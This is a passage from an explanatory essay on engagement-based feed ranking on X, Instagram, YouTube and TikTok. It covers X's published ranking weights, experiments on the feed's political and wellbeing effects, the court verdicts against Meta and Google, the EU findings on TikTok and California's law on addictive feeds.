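With the 2023 weights, the photo scores 0.050 + 0.027 − 0.015 = 0.062. The provocation scores 0.005 + 0.203 − 0.074 = 0.134 and ranks first, almost entirely because of the reply term. With the August 2026 weights, the photo scores 0.051 and the provocation 0.037, so the order reverses. The real formula has many more terms, and JOPR counted about sixty predictions in the August code.

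The negative weights give users some control. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of the 2023 formula, pointed out that people could improve their feeds by spending a little time marking posts they did not want. It also warned that platforms change such weights often, so published tables soon go out of date. X left its published 2023 code largely untouched for years, so outsiders cannot say which weights were in force when researchers collected data in 2024.

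### What the published code leaves out

The May release came with a small demonstration model with two transformer layers, which anyone can download and run. X has not published the full-size model that ranks real feeds, or the records of user behaviour it was trained on. The January and May releases also lacked the weights, which X added in August. Kumari reported that X still withholds the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, because it fears spammers would use them to avoid detection.

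These omissions matter more than they would have in the old system. A reader of the August code can learn that a predicted reply counts 5, but not which posts the network expects people to reply to. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, said that earlier versions had openly revealed preferences for Musk's posts and measurements favouring Republican posts over Democratic ones. A similar preference in the new system could be in the transformer's parameters, where nobody could find it by reading the code. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), other researchers said that the January release did not give them the kind of transparency they needed.

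X let outside researchers train and run its scoring system before the August release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This is good evidence that the code works but weaker evidence about the live feed, because a model trained on different data can rank the same posts differently. Academics have had to collect posts from users' own screens to learn how the feed affects people.

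### What the ranking adds to a timeline

Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking with data from 2023 in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They compared the tweets the ranking chose for each user with those the user would have seen in reverse chronological order, and asked users about both. Each user served as their own comparison, so differences between people who like ranked feeds and people who avoid them could not produce the result. They registered their main analyses in advance, so they could not pick the most striking outcomes afterwards.

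The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side. Political tweets chosen by the ranking tended to be angrier, and users said the tweets it amplified made them feel worse about their political opponents. This fits the correlation between out-group words and sharing that Rathje and colleagues had found, but the audit also shows that a live ranking system exposed people to more of this material than they would have seen on the same service without it.

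Across all topics, users only slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones, and for political tweets they were less likely to prefer the ranked ones. Yet Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer. Milli and colleagues concluded that the ranking served users' revealed preferences but not their stated ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts this combination of longer sessions and little or no gain in satisfaction when content is moreish. The findings do not confirm the model, because users rated single tweets and not the time they had spent. Some users may also have wanted to seem more high-minded to a researcher than they are. That could make them understate how much they enjoy an angry political tweet, though it would have less effect on their ratings of tweets on other subjects.

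In a further analysis, Milli and colleagues tested what would happen if a platform ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. This ranking reduced angry, partisan and hostile content. That result was not obvious in advance because, as noted in the essay version of the audit, people might still prefer hostile content after thinking about it. The ranking may also have strengthened the echo chamber, since people asked which political tweets they want may choose those from their own side. They may give an opponent's tweet a low rating even if it is polite and informative.

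The researchers called this part exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the registered comparisons. They also asked people directly about a limited number of tweets. A platform would have to predict the answers for every post, as YouTube does with its survey model, and careless answers could make those predictions less accurate.

### Switching the ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested whether the feed changes users' opinions over time, which an audit of tweets cannot show. They ran a randomised experiment in summer 2023 without X's cooperation. The polling company YouGov recruited active American users, and the researchers paid each participant to keep either the ranked or the chronological feed for an average of seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

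Before the study, 76% of the participants had used X's default ranked feed and 24% had used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned people in both groups to one feed or the other, so they could test the effects of turning the ranking on and of turning it off, in each case by comparing people who switched with people who kept the same feed.

| Outcome | Began chronological: stayed | Began chronological: switched to ranked | Began ranked: stayed | Began ranked: switched to chronological |
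|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Share of chosen policy priorities that Republicans favour | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held an unfavourable view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

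Turning on the ranking raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved users' opinions towards conservative positions. Users gave more priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. An index combining all the questions on policy and current news rose by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

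Switching the ranked feed off changed none of these opinions significantly. The study would easily have detected an effect as large as that of switching it on, because 3,759 participants started on the ranked feed and only 1,206 on the chronological one.

Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the difference between how warmly they feel towards their own party and the other one. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are harder to change within weeks than a view about a current news story. The effects on opinions seemed to occur mostly among Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to establish this firmly.

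#### Why switching it off did not reverse the change

The researchers also offered participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts under each feed setting. Posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Entertainment accounts made up 51.6% of posts in the ranked feed, compared with 42.4% in the chronological feed, and political activists made up 27.3%, compared with 21.5%. The share from news outlets was lower in the ranked feed, at 11.3% compared with 26.7%.

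The political tilt was much smaller than the drop in news. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% of the feed, and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%, so participants still saw nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones in the ranked feed. What people did after seeing particular accounts may have contributed more to the effect on opinions than the overall balance of posts did.

People who switched the ranking on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists. Once a person follows an activist, that activist's posts appear in the chronological feed too. Gauthier and colleagues checked this by comparing the chronological feeds participants would have seen at the end of the study. The feeds of those who had used the ranking for seven weeks had 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched it on.

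Most people who switched the ranking off had presumably already followed such accounts. Changing the setting did not remove those follows, so the accounts they found most engaging stayed in their feeds. This could also explain why the 2020 Meta experiments found no effect on political attitudes, since they took heavy users off a ranked feed and never introduced the ranking to people who had avoided it.

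Another possible explanation is that people who chose the chronological feed might respond differently to the same posts. They were older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. The evidence on follows is also more limited than the evidence on opinions. Only 556 of the participants who began on the chronological feed supplied data on the accounts they followed, and only 599 participants in either group ran the browser extension at the end.

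The people who changed their opinions were experienced users who had opted out of X's default ranked feed. New users who get that feed from their first day may react more or less strongly. About 85% of the full sample said they had kept to their assigned feed most of the time, so the effect on those who did may be slightly larger than the reported average.

### Replies to posts people dislike

In August 2026, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) announced a study in *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (Stanford HAI, 2026), with the claim that X's algorithm "mistakes outrage for interest". That claim is broader than what the study measured. The paper, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the values people said they held with the values expressed in posts that X promoted.

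The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The users filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which include caring, tradition and personal freedom. They installed a browser extension that collected both of their feeds. A language model trained on human judgements estimated which values each post expressed.

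The researchers then took all the posts from accounts a user followed and estimated how the values in a post affected whether X promoted it to the For You feed. X promoted posts expressing "conservation" values (tradition, conformity and security) and demoted posts about caring for other people and protecting nature. Conservation is different from political conservatism, though the two overlap. The analysis covered only followed accounts, so it does not describe the posts X recommends from strangers.

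To compare these results with people's own values, the researchers used the Spearman rank correlation. It compares two rankings of the same *n* things:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

Here *d* is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings. ρ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose a person ranks four values as caring, security, nature, tradition, while the feed promotes them in the order security, tradition, nature, caring. The differences in rank are 3, 1, 0 and 2, so Σd² = 14 and ρ = 1 − 84/60 = −0.4.

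The correlation between participants' own values and those in posts from accounts they followed averaged 0.30. People had mostly chosen accounts that suited them. The correlation with the values that X promoted averaged −0.15, which is weak but clearly below zero. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second, preregistered study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The finding of misalignment is therefore solid for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

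The paper appears to compare one set of promotion estimates for all users with each person's own ranking. If so, the result describes what the feed promotes on average. It does not establish that X learns what each individual objects to, which would have to be true for Stanford's headline to be correct.

#### The case for a feedback loop

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in how people engage with posts. Likes and reposts tended to match people's values, with correlations of 0.25 for likes and 0.41 for reposts among Democrats, and 0.22 and 0.28 among Republicans. For replies, the correlation was only −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People seem to like and repost what they agree with, but often reply to posts they disagree with.

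The researchers propose a feedback loop based on this. When a user replies to an objectionable post to argue, the ranking model learns to predict replies to similar posts. The large weight on replies then moves those posts up the feed, which gives the user more chances to argue. Replies were only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but they could still matter because the 2023 formula counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a predicted like.

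The loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The analysis of personal engagement used 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, the comparison between Democrats and Republicans uses only about 65 replies. The researchers did not change anyone's replies or feed, and they write that future work must test the mechanism causally. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that the gap between the parties might arise because X has more right-wing content, or because Democrats react differently to content they oppose.

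Stanford's announcement also goes further than the paper by stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the paper's figures, the most common forms of engagement align with people's values. If the researchers are right, the problem comes from a less common action that X weighted heavily.

### Engagement ranking or X's own choices

Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content under the previous owners, so Musk's ownership may not fully explain why the feed moves people to the right. He endorsed Trump in July 2024, about a year after their own experiment and before the collection of Epstein's data. A ranking that only predicts engagement could favour conservative activists if their posts attract more reactions, even if nobody at the company wanted that result.

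Engagement ranking does not affect the amount of political content in the same way on every platform. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook, replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one increased political content. On X in 2023, political posts were more common in the ranked feed (50.2%) than in the chronological one (46.5%). Both companies ranked posts largely by predicted reactions, but their weights, extra rules and users who posted were different. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results.

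The fall in news is similarly hard to interpret. News posts might attract few likes and replies, in which case an engagement ranker would demote them even without a rule about news, or X might have added such a rule. An outside experiment that switches the whole ranking on or off cannot distinguish between these explanations. That would require changing one weight or rule at a time for randomly chosen users, which only X can do on its live system.

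X has since provided one piece of evidence about the weight on predicted replies. In July 2026 it gave priority to posts from mutual followers, meaning two people who follow each other (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*). A month later Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, responded to Epstein and colleagues' findings. He said that predicting replies had contributed most to "ragebait", and that angry replies had caused people to see more of it. According to Bier, X had given predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts, and this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

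JOPR's reading of the code differs on the size of the boost. The boost adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large, not 15 times. It applies only to original posts by mutual followers. If a stranger's provocation has a 4% chance of a reply and a mutual follower's holiday question has a 2% chance, replies added 0.20 to the provocation's score and 0.10 to the question's before the change. Afterwards the provocation still gets 0.20, but the question gets 0.40. X raised competing posts above arguments with strangers without reducing the reward for those arguments.

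Bier published no data, so the claimed improvement is uncertain. But he had little reason to invent the original problem, and his account supports the central step in Epstein and colleagues' loop. It also suggests that the company's choice of weights caused much of the ragebait, because X still ranks posts by predicted engagement and says the results changed greatly when it changed whose replies count most.

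Bier's statement is also the best available evidence that the problem survived the move to the new ranker. According to Social Media Today, Musk said the feed had been "purely AI" since November 2025. Bier dated the fix to July 2026, so the reply effect he described seems to have continued for about eight months after the change. All three academic studies used data from before November 2025, so they measured earlier rankers, and nobody has repeated their measurements on the transformer.

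X has kept changing what the feed is optimised for. *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (Tom's Guide, October 2026) reported that X had introduced one model to predict viewing time more accurately and another to find posts that people read to the end. YouTube made a similar move away from clicks in 2012. X's change could help detailed explanations that few people bother to like, but long arguments can also hold people's attention, and X has not disclosed how much influence the new models have.

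By early December, Mick found that X had begun to label posts that fish for replies. X says its ranking ignores predicted replies to posts with this label. That would remove the reward for reply bait while keeping it for ordinary conversation. The last switch needed to apply the rule is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the switch was on.

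## Instagram, YouTube and TikTok in court and before regulators

Courts can make a company hand over internal documents and make its executives testify under oath, whereas outside researchers could study X's feed only through its published code and the screens of volunteers. In March 2026 American juries ruled against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in two cases about young users, one of which also involved Google's YouTube. The European Commission and the state of California have challenged personalised feeds more directly. These disputes are mainly about compulsive use and harm to young people, not the political effects that researchers measured on X.

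### The Los Angeles verdict

K.G.M., a Californian woman identified in court only by her initials, sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, in 2023. She alleged that they had designed their apps to make people use them compulsively, and that this had caused her, when she was a child, anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance. According to Computer Weekly's *What an LA County Court case means for the future*, her case focused on features such as algorithmic amplification, beauty filters, constant notifications and endless scrolling.

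Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. Zuckerberg and Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, testified. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their apps. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for about two-thirds of the total and Google for the rest. Both companies are appealing.

Six million dollars is a small sum for either company, but K.G.M. was the first of about 1,600 plaintiffs in a consolidated action. Hers was a bellwether case, a trial that helps both sides predict how juries will react to the remaining cases. The verdict is less informative about engagement ranking because K.G.M. challenged several features together. A jury can find an app's design negligent without determining how much of the harm came from the recommender, notifications or filters.

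### Why the plaintiffs attacked design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, generally prevents people from suing a website over what its users post. Under the three-part test used by New Mexico's courts, the law protects a company if it provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information, and somebody else supplied that information. A lawsuit over a user's video that encourages self-starvation would probably meet all three conditions, but one over an app's midnight notifications might not, because the company itself decided to send them.

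The plaintiffs chose their claims with this in mind. The New Mexico Department of Justice, which brought the state's case against Meta, said it had deliberately avoided suing the company as a publisher. In Los Angeles, the trial judge accepted that K.G.M.'s claims were about "product design and other non-speech issues".

Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that an app's design cannot be separated from its content. It contends that nobody would become addicted to an Instagram with the usual infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations if every post were a video of paint drying, so the harm must depend on the posts. The article quotes Eric Goldman, a legal scholar, who considers the line between design and publishing "illusory" because a platform's choices about how to present posts are editorial decisions. If courts treat those choices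 as product design, search engines and small forums could face similar lawsuits over how they sort results.

The paint example shows that the harm requires compelling content, but design could still add to it. The same posts might keep a teenager awake longer if the app sends an alert at midnight, and an experiment could test this by changing the alerts but not the posts. The objection is much stronger for recommendations, because changing how a recommender ranks posts changes which posts people see.

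A court or legislature could regulate the ranking objective without naming any subject or opinion. For example, a rule against using watch time to rank videos would apply equally to football videos and diet videos. It would still change which videos users see, so the legal question is whether that indirect effect makes the rule a restriction on publishing.

Higher courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to addiction lawsuits. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let about 2,400 of these lawsuits proceed without deciding the question, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*. The court said it had no jurisdiction over Meta's appeal at that stage. Its reason, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, was that Section 230 can protect a company from liability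 but not from having to face a lawsuit. Four states seeking $1.4 trillion from Meta were due to go to trial eight days later.

### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta had two phases and resulted in two sums of money with different purposes. In the first phase, a jury decided whether Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. On 24 March 2026, it found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. Jurors counted people under 18 who had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks. The verdict concerned Meta's disclosures, and jurors did not have to decide whether its ranking model was defective.

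In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an old legal category that covers things like polluted rivers and blocked roads. On 6 August he ruled that it had, and ordered the company to pay a further $567 million into a fund. About three-quarters of that is for treating young people. Biedscheid cut the state's proposed 15-year programme to five years and lowered the amount further because other social media companies shared responsibility.

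#### What the internal documents show

The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes several Meta documents on engagement. A May 2020 presentation described approval as a huge reward for teenagers and said that likes, comments and notifications kept them coming back. One graphic had an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions", and another from there to "Less Time Spent". The same presentation noted that the parts of the brain responsible for judgement and planning are still immature in teenagers.

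In August 2022, Meta's researchers reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. They also reported a figure of 7.4% for teenagers who used it late at night, when most people would be asleep. These figures suggest that a substantial minority had a problem, although "behaviour associated with" problematic use is a looser measure than a diagnosis.

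The most direct evidence about the ranking model is a June 2023 presentation, which said that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". This presumably means that predicted reactions counted for more in teenagers' feeds than in adults'. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms who testified for the state, said that Meta could train the same system towards other goals, for example by asking people more often what they valued, or by measuring value over long periods instead of relying on very short experiments.

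Engagement ranking also caused harm unrelated to compulsive scrolling. Meta's apps recommend accounts based on whom a user already follows. In internal tests in June 2019, users who followed children's accounts got recommendations for similar ones. The report on those tests said that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek to exploit children, were teenagers. The recommender had correctly predicted what these users would engage with, so more accurate predictions would have made the problem worse.

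#### What the order requires

Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to a factory, the posts and adverts to its products, and the harm to children to its pollution. He wanted to reduce the harm without shutting down the platforms. His requirements apply to users under 18 in New Mexico.

| Feature | What the order requires |
|---|---|
| Push notifications | None from 10 pm to 7 am, or from 8 am to 3 pm on school days, except messages from connected users and urgent alerts |
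| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Time | No more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined |
| Account recommendations | No minors recommended to adults they are not connected to |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change |
| Ranking of posts | No change |

The time limit amounts to three hours a day. It would mainly affect very heavy users, such as the top 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users, who spent at least 290 minutes a day on that app alone. Meta must also show new teenage users information about safe use, including an explanation of "rabbit holes" (long runs of similar recommendations) and how to reset their recommendations.

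The judge agreed that autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations help cause addictive behaviour, but declined to restrict them for three reasons. Restricting Meta alone could send users to its competitors, which were not part of the case. Changing how the apps present posts could violate Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. And the state's proposals for the algorithm were too vague to enforce. He had earlier told the parties, "I am not a legislative, executive and judicial branch rolled into one", according to News From The States.

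Biedscheid held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the nuisance claim, because the claim concerned the platforms' design. He wrote that the platforms are a nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement". But in deciding the remedy, he treated the part of the platforms that does most of the optimising as too close to publishing for him to change.

Meta has said it will appeal. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). The five-year supervision period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Other courts will face the same choice of remedy. Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones reported in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (2026) that more than 40 states and 1,300 school districts have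 filed public nuisance lawsuits against social media companies.

### The European Commission and TikTok's recommender

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large platforms must assess the risks their services create and take effective steps to reduce them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can therefore object to TikTok's ranking system if the company failed to examine or control its effects, without having to prove that TikTok injured a particular person. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

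On 6 February 2026 the European Commission published preliminary findings on TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It considered TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because users could easily dismiss them. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

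A second set of findings in July concerned the protection of minors. The third, on 6 November, concerned the recommender. The Commission said that when people repeatedly watch or like videos about weight loss, for example, the system treats this as interest and recommends more. Repeated exposure could make someone more anxious or worsen an eating disorder. According to StartupCafe's *Fenomenul „rabbit hole” pe TikTok*, the Commission found that pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's request to see less of something.

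An invented formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a feed gives a video one point for each second it expects a person to watch, and subtracts 20 times the probability that they will press "not interested". For someone recovering from an eating disorder, a diet video might have an expected 25 seconds of viewing and a 20% chance of the button, so it scores 25 − 4 = 21. A cooking video with an expected 15 seconds and a 1% chance of the button scores 15 − 0.2 = 14.8, so the diet video ranks first. The system has learned from the person's objections, but the formula gives them too little weight to offset the extra ten seconds of viewing.

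The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on preferences that users state explicitly and stop using viewing time to recommend videos. In the example, removing viewing time would put the cooking video first. The proposal is striking because YouTube adopted watch time in 2012 to correct problems with using clicks as a signal. TikTok would also still have likes, which the Commission names as part of the same loop, and someone with an eating disorder may like the diet videos as well as watch them.

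TikTok said the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements and that it gave users direct control over what they saw, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok can respond and propose changes before the Commission reaches a final decision. It is still unclear how much the recommender contributes to low mood. A run of sad videos can be a symptom of low mood as well as a cause, because people who are already unhappy may look for them. TikTok could separate the two by reducing the influence of viewing time on recommendations for randomly chosen users and measuring both their mood and what they watch.

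### California's law on personalised feeds

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) prohibits platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's verifiable consent, a restriction the New Mexico judge thought a court could not impose. An "addictive feed" is one that a platform personalises using a person's past behaviour. The law also requires platforms to turn personalisation off by default and limit a minor's default feed to one hour a day. By 2027 platforms must assess whether each user is a minor.

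Meta, Google and TikTok argued that California's addictive-feeds law violated their freedom of speech, and asked a federal court to suspend it. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The companies relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that protects a platform's choices about which content to allow. Davila accepted that banning posts about self-harm expresses a moral judgement. But a platform recommends cat videos because a model predicts that somebody will watch them, not because its managers hold a view about cats. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

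That description fits the prediction step better than the rest of the system, because a company also chooses how much weight its feed gives each kind of behaviour. The companies can call these choices editorial judgement, while California can answer that a company choosing a weight to increase use is not judging the posts. The distinction is hardest to apply to a decision like YouTube's not to recommend flat-Earth videos, which is a judgement about content within an engagement-based recommender.

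In 2024 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court outside California, took a different view of recommendations in a case over the death of a ten-year-old girl who had tried a "blackout challenge" that TikTok recommended to her. It held that the algorithm's choices were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230, which covers only other people's content, did not protect the company from certain claims. Under that reasoning, platforms may lose Section 230's protection but gain a stronger free speech defence, which Davila's reasoning denies them.

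Davila again refused to pause the law later in August, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. On 10 September the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block it, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replied on 6 October that personalised feeds are habit-forming and cause "an array of harms to children", in a filing quoted by MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

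### How much use people would rather avoid

Economists have tested the claim about compulsive use with experiments on adults. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 Americans with Android phones and tracked the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily limits. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to use it. But people who had the tool reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%, even though they weren't paid to.

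The researchers also paid some people to use the apps less for three weeks. These participants still used the apps less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Combining both results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use. This figure is close to the share of unwanted viewing in the earlier example based on Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

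The 31% is a share of time, not the share of users who are addicted. The estimate depends on the model, and the participants were adult volunteers during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many had little else to do. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that time spent reliably measures what people want. It supports the general claim in K.G.M.'s lawsuit more than it supports claims about particular features, because the experiment did not change the apps.

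### What happens when people stop

The largest experiments on wellbeing pay people to deactivate their accounts. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had Americans leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, which freed about an hour a day. Participants' wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations, and many used Facebook less after the study ended.

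*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), by Allcott and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment from the 2020 election project that also tested chronological feeds. Among 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some deactivated their account for six weeks and the rest for only one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. An exploratory analysis suggested that women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect.

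These effects are small for an individual but could matter across a population. Suppose depression scores follow a bell curve and 20% of people score above a clinical threshold. If everyone's score fell by 0.06 standard deviations, the share above the threshold would drop to about 18.4%, a reduction of roughly one case in 12. A small average effect can also include large harm to a few people, the kind of harm K.G.M. alleged.

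Deactivation studies may miss effects on whole communities, because a person who leaves still has friends on the platform. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) addressed this by studying Facebook's gradual introduction at American colleges from 2004. Facebook's arrival at a college worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, apparently because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook did not introduce its News Feed until September 2006, so much of this effect must have come from the social network itself, before any engagement-ranked feed existed.

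### The dispute over adolescents

Zachary Ward, a health scientist who testified for the state in the New Mexico case, gave much larger estimates. Using a 2023 survey of the state's pupils, he estimated that 26% of young people with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. The figure was 20% for anxiety and 40% for disordered eating among middle-school pupils.

Epidemiologists call this kind of figure an attributable fraction. A common formula is

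attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

where *p* is the proportion of people exposed to the risk and *RR*, the relative risk, is how many times more common the condition is among them. If 80% of young people were heavy users and depression were 1.44 times as common among them, the fraction would be 0.352 / 1.352, or 26%. But suppose half of the extra risk came from something else, such as family problems that make teenagers both unhappy and more likely to be online. The causal relative risk would then be 1.22 and the fraction only 15%.

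Ward adjusted for the other factors the survey measured and reviewed the wider literature. A survey taken at one time still cannot rule out unmeasured causes, or the possibility that depression leads to heavier use. Meta's experts, including the psychologist Laurence Steinberg, testified that the studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harm. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred experts who considered all the evidence together. He also applied a legal standard that required Meta's platforms to be a substantial contributing cause, but not necessarily the only or main one.

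Researchers also disagree about whether social media harms adolescents. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences concluded in a 2023 report that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who testified for New Mexico, and Jonathan Haidt have argued that such figures understate the problem because they combine girls with boys and social media with television. They find considerably stronger associations for girls' use of social media.

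Studies that follow the same children over time also conflict. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata and colleagues, 2025) tracked almost 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's use rose above their own average, they had slightly more depressive symptoms a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester and found no evidence that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression.

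Experiments could settle the direction of causation, but few include adolescents. Ferguson (2024), in *Do social media experiments prove a link with mental health*, combined 27 experiments, mostly on young adults, and found an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that the average combines breaks of about a day, which may cause withdrawal, with reductions lasting weeks, which more often helped.

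Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024) ran one of the few trials with children, asking Danish families to limit leisure screen time to three hours a week for two weeks. Parents reported considerably fewer emotional and behavioural problems in their children, an improvement of about 0.5 standard deviations. But the parents knew which group they were in, and the limit also covered television and games.

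There is therefore good evidence that leaving Facebook or Instagram makes the average adult slightly happier, but much weaker evidence on how much social media harms the average teenager. Nearly all of this evidence compares using a platform with using it less or not at all. None of these studies kept teenagers on the same app while changing what its ranking model was trained to maximise, which is the comparison needed to evaluate the Commission's proposal on viewing time.

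The new rules may provide some of the missing evidence. If the New Mexico order survives the appeal, researchers could compare the state's teenagers with those in neighbouring states, but that would test the limits on hours, notifications and like counts. SB 976 comes closer to testing the feed itself because it turns personalisation off. But its one-hour limit starts at the same time, so any improvement among Californian teenagers could come from the different feed or from spending less time on it.

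## Feeds ranked for something other than engagement

Researchers have run several experiments in which adults stay on the same platform and only the ranking changes, though such experiments are missing for teenagers. They ran most of these without the companies' help, because a browser extension can rearrange a feed before it reaches the screen, and the social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Companies have also tested other signals in their own rankers, usually by adding them to predicted engagement.

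### Turning down the loudest accounts

William Brady, who had led the earlier study of outrage on Twitter, tested three feeds on Bluesky over the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. His team randomly assigned 2,000 active users, all Democrats or Republicans, to one of the feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, one feed imitated the engagement ranking of X and Meta, and one was chronological. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", ranked down people who post extremely often and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely.

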